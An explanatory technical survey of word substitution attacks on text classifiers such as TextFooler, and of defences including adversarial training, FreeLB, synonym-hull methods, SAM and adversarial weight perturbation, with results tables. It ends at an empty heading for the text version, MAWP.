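# Weight Perturbation as a Defence Against Adversarial Word Substitution

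## Word substitution attacks and training against them

A text classifier sorts writing into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose answers can change when someone swaps a few words for near-synonyms, even if a human reader would see the same meaning. A word substitution attack is a systematic search for swaps that change the classifier's answer. Weight perturbation is one defence. During training, the developer repeatedly moves the model's parameters a short way in the direction that does most harm, then corrects the model from there. The aim is a model that small changes hardly damage. Researchers developed the idea for image classification around 2020 and applied it to text in 2022.

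### From words to probabilities

A network computes with numbers, so the classifier first looks up each word in a table that holds one row of a few hundred numbers per word. Such a row is a word vector, or embedding. The sequence of vectors, written $x$, passes through the layers of the network and comes out as one score $s_c(x)$ for each category $c$. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

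$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_c(x))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c'}(x))}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a positive film review a score of 2.75 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". It then assigns "positive" a probability of 0.94 and chooses that label. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, which here is 2.75. The classifier's answer stays correct as long as the margin stays above zero.

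The weights, $w$, are the adjustable numbers inside the network, including the word vectors. BERT, the language model used in most experiments in this field, has 110 million of them in its common version. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually $L(w,x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$ for a text $x$ with correct label $y$. The loss is 0.06 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.94, and 0.78 when the probability is 0.46. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increases, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Adversarial training uses both this gradient and the gradient for the word vectors of a particular text, which gives the small change to the input that would raise the loss fastest.

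### An attack that follows the probabilities

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe the model's outputs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted category and its probability.

Take the invented review "A tender film with superb acting", which a classifier rightly labels positive. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. (If a deletion alone flips the answer, the rise in the wrong class's probability counts as well.) It sets aside stop words such as "a" and "with", and starts on the most influential word that remains. For that word it collects up to 50 synonyms, drops those that change the part of speech or shift the sentence's meaning too far,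 and tries the rest one at a time. With made-up probabilities and only three synonyms per word, the search might run like this:

| Text sent to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A tender film with superb acting | 0.94 |
| A tender film with acting | 0.71 |
| A film with superb acting | 0.82 |
| The review without one of its other four words | 0.91 or more |
| A tender film with excellent acting | 0.95 |
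| A tender film with splendid acting | 0.88 |
| A tender film with grand acting | 0.67 |
| A gentle film with grand acting | 0.64 |
| A soft film with grand acting | 0.46 |
| A fond film with grand acting | 0.41 |

The attack tries synonyms for "superb" first because that word has the most influence on the prediction. None of them changes the predicted label, so the attack keeps "grand", which lowers the probability of "positive" the most. It then tries synonyms for "tender", and two of them push that probability below one half. TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, say "soft", and stops after thirteen queries.

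The attacker uses the classifier's probabilities to choose which word to attack first and which failed swaps to keep as steps towards a successful one. "Grand" did not fool the classifier, but it lowered the probability from 0.94 to 0.67, so it was worth keeping. If a text has ten replaceable words with fifty synonyms each, an attacker without the probabilities would have to search blindly among more than 10<sup>17</sup> different texts, whereas the greedy search needs at most 500 trial swaps. A classifier with misleading probabilities can therefore stall the search without being any harder to fool.

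The greedy search is very effective against undefended models. On IMDB film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words, using 1,134 queries per review. The accuracy of an older convolutional network fell from 89.2% to zero. Short news items needed more changes, 22% of the words on average, so it is less certain that every altered text kept its meaning.

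Two other attacks appear throughout the literature. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them and uses a BERT language model to propose substitutes that fit the surrounding sentence, whereas TextFooler draws on a fixed synonym space. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mixes word swaps with misspellings, such as a dropped letter or a zero in place of an "o", and keeps whichever edit lowers the correct class's probability most. Misspellings are a weaker threat than well-chosen synonyms in one respect, because a spell-checker can catch them, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*.

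### Measuring resistance

Researchers mostly report three numbers, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set out in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences against word substitution. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacker has tried to make it misclassify each one. The number of queries is the average number of texts the attacker sends to the model per attempt. In the benchmark, undefended BERT has a clean accuracy of 94.5% on AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories. TextFooler reduces that accuracy to 19.1%, using 317 queries.

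A failed search tries all its candidates and raises the average number of queries, so that average is not independent evidence alongside accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack is specific to one attack and one query budget. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) first applied weight perturbation to this problem in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, and they point out that a more sophisticated search may succeed where another has failed. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

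### Training as a contest

The obvious defence is to attack the training texts and train on the altered versions too, with their correct labels. In the 2021 benchmark, this doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News to 38.6%, but accuracy reached only 19.0% on the much longer IMDB reviews. The defender also has to know the attack in advance. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) instead replaces random words with synonyms, drawing new ones in every pass over the data. This raised the accuracy of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, from 26.3% to 82.2% on IMDB under the synonym attack PWWS. However, the method also swaps words at random when the finished model is in use, so the probabilities an attacker sees may vary between queries, and some of the gain may come from that.

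Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the general idea its standard form. Let $\delta$ be an input perturbation and $S$ the set of perturbations open to the attacker. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that maximises the loss on an example under the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the loss after the attack. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. If the trained model had a small loss even at the true inner maximum, no attack within $S$ could fool it.

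Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the result has left $S$, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. They worked with images, where $S$ lets every pixel change by a tiny amount. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, it reached different peaks of almost the same height. This evidence from images suggests, but does not prove, that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-following attacker can do.

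### Moving word vectors instead of words

The inner maximisation is harder for text than for images because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. No word is one per cent of the way from "superb" to "grand", for example. Following the gradient therefore almost always leads to a point among the word vectors where there is no word. Searching over real words instead takes too many queries to repeat throughout training. At TextFooler's rate of 1,134 queries per review, a single pass over IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take about 28 million queries.

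Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore perturbed the word vectors instead of the words. They moved the vectors one step of fixed length $\epsilon$ along the normalised gradient of the loss. They rescaled the word vectors to a standard size because the model could otherwise have made the perturbation harmless by learning very long vectors. A perturbed vector matches no word, and an attacker can enter only words, so they proposed the method as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence.

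FreeLB, the method of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, had the same purpose. It runs PGD on the word vectors for $K$ steps:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the perturbation back inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$. Plain PGD training uses only the final $\delta$ to update the weights. FreeLB instead averages the weight gradients over all $K$ steps before it makes one update. This takes almost no extra computation, because the weight gradients can be computed along with $g$. It acts like training on a batch $K$ times as large, with every example present at several strengths of perturbation. FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3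 to 79.4.

Zhu and colleagues call their attacker strictly stronger than one who swaps words, because it can reach points that no word occupies. That holds only if the ball around each word's vector also contains the vectors of its synonyms, and in practice its radius $\epsilon$ was very small. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, standard FreeLB reached 31.6% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News. Their variant, FreeLB++, removed the limit on the radius and took up to 30 steps. It reached 51.5%, with clean accuracy slightly up at 95.1%. Taking more than 30 steps made results worse, presumably because the perturbed inputs no longer resembled the original text. Under BERT-Attack on the same data, however, FreeLB++ scored two points below standard FreeLB.

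### Regions built from synonyms

A ball extends equally far in every direction, while a word's synonyms lie in only a few. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replace the ball with the convex hull of the synonyms' vectors, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. Every point in it is a weighted average,

$$\hat{v} = \sum_j \beta_j v_j, \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \beta_j = 1$$

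where $v_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th synonym and the word itself counts as one of them. Their method, ASCC, searches for the proportions $\beta_j$ that raise the loss most. Since an even blend of ten synonyms is no more a word than a random point in a ball is, the search also pays a penalty for spreading the proportions widely, which pushes it towards a single real synonym. The penalty matters: in one comparison it raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. For an LSTM on IMDB under an attack that uses a genetic algorithm, training with a ball gave 20.1%, training with the smallest box around the synonyms 64.7%, and ASCC 79.0%.

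*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces DNE, which also uses hulls but starts from random mixtures. It draws the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to choose random shares that add up to one), widens the hull to include synonyms of synonyms, and then follows the gradient to points inside the hull where the model's loss is higher. When the model is in use, DNE draws several mixtures for each text and averages the predictions. In both methods, a training step updates the vectors of a whole group of synonyms together, so the group keeps its shape as the model learns.

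The weakness of defences such as DNE and ASCC is that they rely on a synonym list. Their strong early results came from experiments in which the attacker used the same list. When Li and colleagues gave the defender a separate list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News fell from 44.9% to 28.7% for DNE and from 39.0% to 28.2% for ASCC, which put both below plain FreeLB, a method that uses no list. Real attackers do not publish their synonym lists, so the separate-list figures are more realistic.

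### Two reasons to perturb weights

All these defences depend on anticipating the attacker's inputs. Xu and colleagues argue for perturbing the weights during training because no defender can enumerate every possible input, but the defender fully controls the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), the image-classification work they build on, adds that a change to the weights affects the loss on all examples at once, whereas an input perturbation is a worst case for a single example. Both papers perturb the weights only during training. The finished model's weights stay fixed, the attacker can alter only the input, and success is measured by accuracy under attack.

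Other researchers perturb weights because they expect the weights themselves to change. Engineers round weights to fewer digits to save memory (quantisation), low-voltage chips flip stored bits by accident, and an intruder with access to the hardware can flip them deliberately. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, study robustness to such changes and explicitly distinguish it from adversarial weight perturbation. Success in this setting means that the model's answer stays the same when its weights change, and the input need not be adversarial. A guarantee of this kind does not establish how many synonym swaps a text can undergo before the answer changes.

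Training a network to withstand changes to its weights does not necessarily help it withstand changes to its input. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that, in experiments on image classifiers, small weight perturbations during training somewhat improved resistance to changed inputs, while large ones reduced it markedly. The paper's explanation is that a network has limited capacity, and the capacity it uses to withstand large weight changes is unavailable for withstanding input changes.

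## How adversarial weight perturbation works in image classifiers

Two methods from 2020, both developed on image classifiers, train a network at the most harmful weights close to its current ones. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the simpler of the two, does this with ordinary inputs so that the model makes fewer mistakes on new data. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does it with attacked inputs so that the resistance a model acquires in adversarial training carries over to new data.

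### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A large network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so very different settings of the weights can bring the training loss close to zero. Some of these settings work better than others on new data, and researchers have long suspected that the better ones are flat, meaning that the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. One intuition is that the loss on new data looks like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. Such a shift would hardly change the loss at a flat setting, but could raise it a lot at a setting where the loss rises steeply nearby.

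Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, built this preference into the training objective. Let $L(w)$ be the average loss on the training data, $v$ a change to the weights, and $\rho$ the greatest length that $v$ may have. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, SAM looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L(w+v)$$

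The inner maximum is $L(w)$ plus the sharpness, which is the most that the loss can rise within a distance $\rho$ of $w$. Training therefore lowers the loss and the sharpness together.

As in adversarial training, the true maximum is out of reach, so SAM treats the loss near $w$ as a plain slope, $L(w+v) \approx L(w) + v \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $w$. Among all changes of length $\rho$, the one that points along the gradient raises this approximation most:

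$$\hat{v} = \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

SAM moves the weights by $\hat{v}$, computes a second gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w+\hat{v})$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because $\hat{v}$ also depends on $w$, the full derivative has another term, which Foret and colleagues dropped to save time. When they put it back in an initial experiment, the results were worse, and they had no explanation.

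Each SAM update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. For a fair comparison, Foret and colleagues trained the ordinary models for twice as many epochs, or passes over the data. The SAM models were still more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, SAM reduced the error of a WideResNet (a common type of convolutional network) from 2.2% to 1.6%. SAM also found flatter solutions. The greatest curvature of the loss in any direction was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. SAM involves no attacker, since it computes the loss on unaltered images.

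### Robust overfitting

An ordinary network's test accuracy usually keeps improving even after the network has memorised its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images can drop while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, an effect called robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network classified 56.8% of the attacked test images correctly shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, but only 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

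Early stopping is a simple remedy in which the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and keeps the checkpoint that does best under attack. It gave the 2017 method an error of 43.2% under attack, against a published 43.4% for TRADES, a newer method that balances accuracy on clean images with stability under attack. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from stopping at the right time. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, and none did better than early stopping alone. Extra unlabelled images helped at some checkpoints, but accuracy varied greatly from one epoch to the next.

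Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang studied the problem in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. After 200 epochs, their ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. This robust generalisation gap was 41 points, while the corresponding gap in ordinary training stays below ten.

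Wu and colleagues suspected that the gap was related to the flatness of the loss surface. They moved the network's weights in random directions and plotted how much the loss on attacked images rose. Two earlier groups had found no such link, but they had attacked only the original network and reused the same images at every point. An attack tailored to one set of weights is less effective against another, so those groups underestimated the loss. Wu and colleagues ran a new attack at every point. They found that the loss surface stayed flat up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and then grew steadily sharper as the gap widened. The same pattern appeared in two other architectures, on two other datasets and with other learning-rate schedules.

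The pattern also held across training methods. TRADES and three other improvements on plain adversarial training all had flatter surfaces and smaller gaps, although none was designed to flatten the surface. This is still only a correlation, and overfitting could be causing the sharper surfaces.

Early stopping, one of those improvements, also shows why a small gap is not enough. It had the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but not the highest accuracy on attacked test images, because the network had reached only about 60% accuracy on attacked *training* images when training stopped. A method must flatten the surface without holding back learning on the training set.

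### One training step

AWP flattens the surface directly. It adds a second adversary to the objective of adversarial training:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{v}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(w+v,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i) \qquad \text{with} \quad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\, \|w_l\| \;\text{ for every layer } l$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the input perturbation for image $i$, and $w_l$ and $v_l$ are the parts of $w$ and $v$ that belong to layer $l$. The relative perturbation size is $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.005, each layer's weights may move by up to half a per cent of their length. In the standard version, one training step runs as follows.

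1. Take a batch of images and attack each one with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights. Move each layer along its part of the gradient by the fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's own length.
3. Compute the gradient again at the moved weights, with the same attacked images.
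4. Return to the original weights and apply this second gradient to them.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, $(3, 4)$, which form a vector of length 5. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the layer may move by 0.05. If the gradient points in the direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the perturbation is $(-0.04, 0.03)$ and the moved weights are $(2.96, 4.03)$. If the gradient at the moved weights is $(-1, 0.5)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, the update is $(0.1, -0.05)$. AWP adds this update to the original weights, which gives $(3.1, 3.95)$. Adding it to the moved weights would make every update include the deliberately harmful perturbation.

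The second and third steps are SAM's two gradients, computed on attacked images. SAM doubles the computation of ordinary training, but AWP adds only about 8% to that of adversarial training, which already needs ten gradients for the attack and one for the update. AWP adds one more. Wu and colleagues found that taking five or ten steps for the weight perturbation instead of one made almost no difference, and that alternating several times between attacking the images and perturbing the weights brought only small gains.

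### Why the size is relative

SAM limits the combined change to all the weights to a fixed length, 0.05 by default. AWP sets a separate limit for each layer, in proportion to the length of that layer's weight vector, partly because typical weights are much larger in some layers than in others, so no single length suits every layer.

The other reason for using a relative limit is that the weights in many of these networks can be rescaled without changing the output. These networks use the ReLU function between layers, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If all the weights in one layer were multiplied by 10 and those in the next were divided by 10, the network would still give the same output for every image. But a change of fixed length would now be ten times smaller relative to the first layer and ten times larger relative to the second, so the measured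 sharpness would differ even though the classifier was the same. A relative limit avoids this problem because it scales with the weights. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their word vectors for much the same reason.

### One change for the whole batch

Each image in a batch has its own input perturbation, but all the images share one weight perturbation. In the formula, the maximum over $v$ is therefore outside the average and the maximum over $\delta_i$ is inside it, and the two cannot be swapped.

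Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on image $i$ with respect to the weights. A small shared change of length $r$ can raise the average loss by about $r\,\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\|$. If each image had its own weight change of that length, the average could rise by about $\frac{r}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|$, which is never smaller and usually much larger. Suppose two images have gradients of equal length that point in opposite directions. Separate changes could raise both losses, but any shared change that raises one loss lowers the other by about as much. A shared perturbation chosen to raise the average loss therefore follows directions that raise the loss on many images at once, rather than directions specific to single images.

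Wu and colleagues regard this as AWP's strength because it complements the image-by-image attack, but evidence from SAM suggests otherwise. Foret and colleagues divided each batch into groups of $m$ images, perturbed the weights separately for each group and averaged the resulting gradients. On a small network, lower values of $m$ tended to give better accuracy on new data. Sharpness measured over small groups also better predicted the gap between training and test performance.

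*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) offers a possible explanation. It proves that SAM minimises sharpness in the worst direction when the whole training set shares one perturbation, but minimises the average sharpness over all directions when each example has its own. The theory behind SAM ties performance on new data to average sharpness. AWP falls between these two cases because each batch of 128 images, out of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, shares one perturbation. However, the SAM results come from unaltered images, so they only suggest that smaller groups might suit AWP too.

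### Results on images

Wu and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with AWP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using a ResNet-18 and a 20-step PGD attack. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack at the best and last checkpoints.

| Dataset | Plain, best | Plain, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
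|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 |
| SVHN | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised accuracy by 10.3 points at the last checkpoint but by only 2.6 points at the best. Early stopping alone would have recovered 8.35 points for the plain model, so a developer who already stops early should expect AWP to add only two or three points. Both "best" figures are slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test images. AWP does make it far less important to stop training at the right time. Its last checkpoint beats the plain model's best by almost two points on CIFAR-10, although some overfitting remains on SVHN.

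Wu and colleagues tested four older remedies, two penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, with settings that Rice and colleagues had already tuned. All four reduced the fall late in training, but their best checkpoints scored between 51.60% and 52.87%, no better than the plain model with early stopping.

AWP improved robustness on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy on clean images at the best checkpoint from 85.57% to 82.00%. Clean accuracy also fell by two points on CIFAR-100, but rose by almost two on SVHN. When the attack was limited by the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, AWP improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images on all three datasets.

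Testing against a single attack can overstate how robust a defence is, so Wu and colleagues also used AutoAttack, this time on a larger WideResNet. AutoAttack combines four attacks, three with access to the gradients and one without, and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. AWP raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04%, and that of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%. The smallest gain, from 59.53% to 60.05%, was for a method that already trained on 500,000 additional unlabelled images.

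These gains are modest, but they persist under an attack that does not rely on gradients alone, so AWP is unlikely to be merely hiding the gradients an attacker would follow. Wu and colleagues also support the method with a PAC-Bayes bound, a theoretical limit on the gap between training and test performance.

### The size and direction of the change

AWP clearly improved both plain adversarial training and TRADES at relative sizes from 0.001 to 0.005. Smaller changes hardly flatten the surface, and larger ones make the network hard to train. At 0.02 the surface was flatter and the gap smaller than at any other size, but accuracy on attacked images fell in both training and testing. The upper end of the useful range is not quite certain. Wu and colleagues report the same 55.39% for CIFAR-10 twice, once with a size of 0.01 and once with 0.005. In a separate comparison, they found that plain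 adversarial training still improved at 0.01.

The direction of a weight perturbation matters much more than its size. Researchers had perturbed weights at random long before 2020 to regularise training. When Wu and colleagues moved a trained network's weights in a random direction, the loss on attacked images rose noticeably only at a relative size of 1, where the change is as long as the weight vector. In the direction AWP chooses, a relative size of 0.005 raised the loss far more.

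This is to be expected in a space with millions of dimensions. The share of a random step that points along the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the share is about 0.0003, and almost all of the step goes in directions that hardly affect the loss.

Random perturbation also failed as a training method. Perturbations up to a size of 0.3 left both the surface and the accuracy on attacked test images almost unchanged. Perturbations of 0.6 or more flattened the surface, but they were so large that the network could no longer learn the training set properly, and accuracy fell.

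Random changes are more useful where the threat itself is random. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) study analog chips, which use little energy but store weights imprecisely. They wanted networks that stay accurate on unaltered images when noise disturbs the weights. When the disturbance was small, training with SAM gave better results than training with any amount of random noise. When it was large, random noise was better, because SAM's large worst-case steps led to regions where the gradient almost vanishes and learning stalls. Both methods improved when the perturbations started small and grew during training.

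### Perturbing only on the easy examples

Wu and colleagues attribute AWP's success to a flatter loss surface, which they say narrows the gap between training and test robustness. Chaojian Yu and colleagues dispute part of this in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation sizes from one-eighth to eight times the standard, and found that large perturbations lowered accuracy under attack. If resistance to weight changes were valuable in itself, more of it should not have hurt. They conclude that AWP helps mainly because it stops robust overfitting.

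To find out which images the perturbation needs to act on, they sorted the attacked training images by their current loss and computed the weight perturbation from one group at a time. Using only the low-loss images, which the network already classifies well despite the attack, was enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Using the high-loss images did not stop the overfitting at all and lowered accuracy under attack. A plausible explanation is that the network overfits by memorising easy images, and that the perturbation prevents this by making them harder to classify again, which is unnecessary for images the network has not yet learned.

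The remedy of Yu and colleagues follows from this. It computes the weight perturbation only from attacked images whose loss is at most a threshold $c$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \nabla_v\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[L_i(w+v) \le c\right] L_i(w+v)$$

$L_i$ is the loss on attacked image $i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. After each step, the method rescales $v$ to the length $\gamma\|w\|$. It repeats this up to ten times, stopping early once every image in the batch has a loss above $c$. The weight update then uses the whole batch, as in AWP.

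With $c = 0$ the method reduces to plain adversarial training, and with no upper limit on $c$ it becomes AWP. The best value on CIFAR-10 was 1.7. A loss of 1.7 corresponds to a probability of 18% for the correct class, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Early in training hardly any attacked image has a loss this low, so the method barely perturbs the weights. The perturbation increases as the network learns, much like the gradual increase that Jacobson and colleagues recommend, except that the losses determine the timing.

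With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack was as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.32 | 45.08 |
| AWP | 55.54 | 54.64 |
| Perturbation on low-loss images only | 58.55 | 58.01 |

The restricted method gained another three points over AWP. On a larger WideResNet, it also recovered the accuracy that AWP lost on clean images, reaching 86.86%, compared with 85.67% for AWP and 86.52% for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, however, it beat AWP by less than 0.3 points.

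The size of the gain also depends on the attack. On the WideResNet, the restricted method beat AWP by 4.3 points under PGD, which tries to raise the loss, but by only 0.8 under C&W, which tries to shrink the margin. If a change in training makes the loss less useful to the attacker, accuracy under PGD will rise more than true resistance does, so the smaller figure is the safer estimate. But when Yu and colleagues added their method to TRADES, the improvement over AWP was larger under C&W (2.2 points) than under PGD (1.3).

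These experiments count against the flatness explanation but do not refute it. Large perturbations flatten the surface and still lower accuracy, but Wu and colleagues saw the same at a size of 0.02 and attributed it to poorer learning on the training set, which fits their view that flatness helps only if training succeeds. Early stopping cannot account for all of AWP's benefit, because AWP also raises accuracy at the best checkpoint by about three points. Flatness may produce that gain directly, or a network that no longer overfits may simply go on learning for the remaining hundred epochs. The results for low-loss and high-loss images favour the second explanation, since the flatness argument gives no reason why it should matter which images the perturbation comes from.

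### Where the method stands now

Robust overfitting is still an open problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and notes that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it. It is more severe when the attack is stronger. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), accuracy fell markedly when the attacker could change colour values by up to 8, and much less when the limit was 2. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), robust overfitting also occurs in a form of adversarial training that limits the average change over the whole dataset instead of the change to each image.

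Some researchers think that remedies such as AWP don't address the underlying cause of robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes much of the work on robust overfitting as heuristics and looks for the cause in the objective of adversarial training. Usually, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises, but this loss is only a stand-in for the attacker's goal of causing a wrong answer. In the proposed alternative, the attacker directly seeks a negative margin while the defender still minimises the loss. Robust overfitting disappeared in the experiments with this version.

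The largest gains since 2020 have come from more data. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. They trained it on CIFAR-10's own training images, had it produce up to 50 million new ones, and ran adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images. This eliminated robust overfitting. Under AutoAttack their WideResNets reached the following accuracies, in per cent, beside the figure for TRADES with AWP:

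| Training | Network | Generated images | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 200 | 56.17 |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35 |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to AWP, since the later models trained for longer and the last one is much larger. Even so, the smaller network trained with a million generated images is seven points ahead. If overfitting comes from memorising easy images, it makes sense that new images would prevent it. In the run with 20 million generated images, these made up four fifths of the training examples, and the network trained on each one only about five times, compared with 200 times for each photograph in AWP's experiments.

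Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call generated data arguably the most effective remedy so far. They also train the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representation of each image, and reach 72.03% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Their recipe for WideResNets, taken from Wang and colleagues, includes TRADES and weight averaging but not AWP. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights over many updates, and it too can lead to flatter solutions. The strongest image classifiers may therefore still benefit from flatness, even without AWP.

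Developers still use AWP as a component that adds little computation to other methods. *SAFE* (2026) uses it in brain-computer interfaces, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their recordings. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes it in a study of robust fine-tuning for models that combine images and language. *GRAPE* (2026) uses AWP's idea of stabilising training through the weights, but criticises AWP for working within a network of fixed size and instead lets the network grow during training. AWP now best suits tasks with limited data and no good generator to supply more, because it needs no extra examples and little extra time.

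## The version for text: perturbing word vectors and weights together

Xu and colleagues adapt weight perturbation to text in a method called MAWP (mixed adversarial training with accumulated weight perturbation), which builds on FreeLB. At every step of FreeLB's search for harmful shifts of the word vectors, MAWP also moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss. It then changes the weights once more at the end of each batch. This last change has a different purpose from the search for flat regions, and AWP has no equivalent.

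### Why AWP did not carry over directly

Xu and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments the existing image methods gave text classifiers inferior robustness and took a long time to train. They attribute this to the discrete nature of text, but they don't publish the experiments or explain how discreteness causes these problems. The likely reason is that AWP computes its weight perturbation on images that PGD has just attacked, and no attack produces real altered sentences with as little computation. Xu and colleagues found that weight perturbation worked better on text when they combined it with shifts in the word vectors.

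This explanation is only partly convincing. AWP already perturbs inputs and weights together, and word vectors are as continuous as pixels. When training runs on shifted word vectors, PGD works on text much as it does on images, and AWP can use its output unchanged. Xu and colleagues built two such combinations as baselines, AWP with PGD and AWP with FreeLB. MAWP adds a new way of interleaving the two searches and an extra update at the end.

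### One batch, step by step

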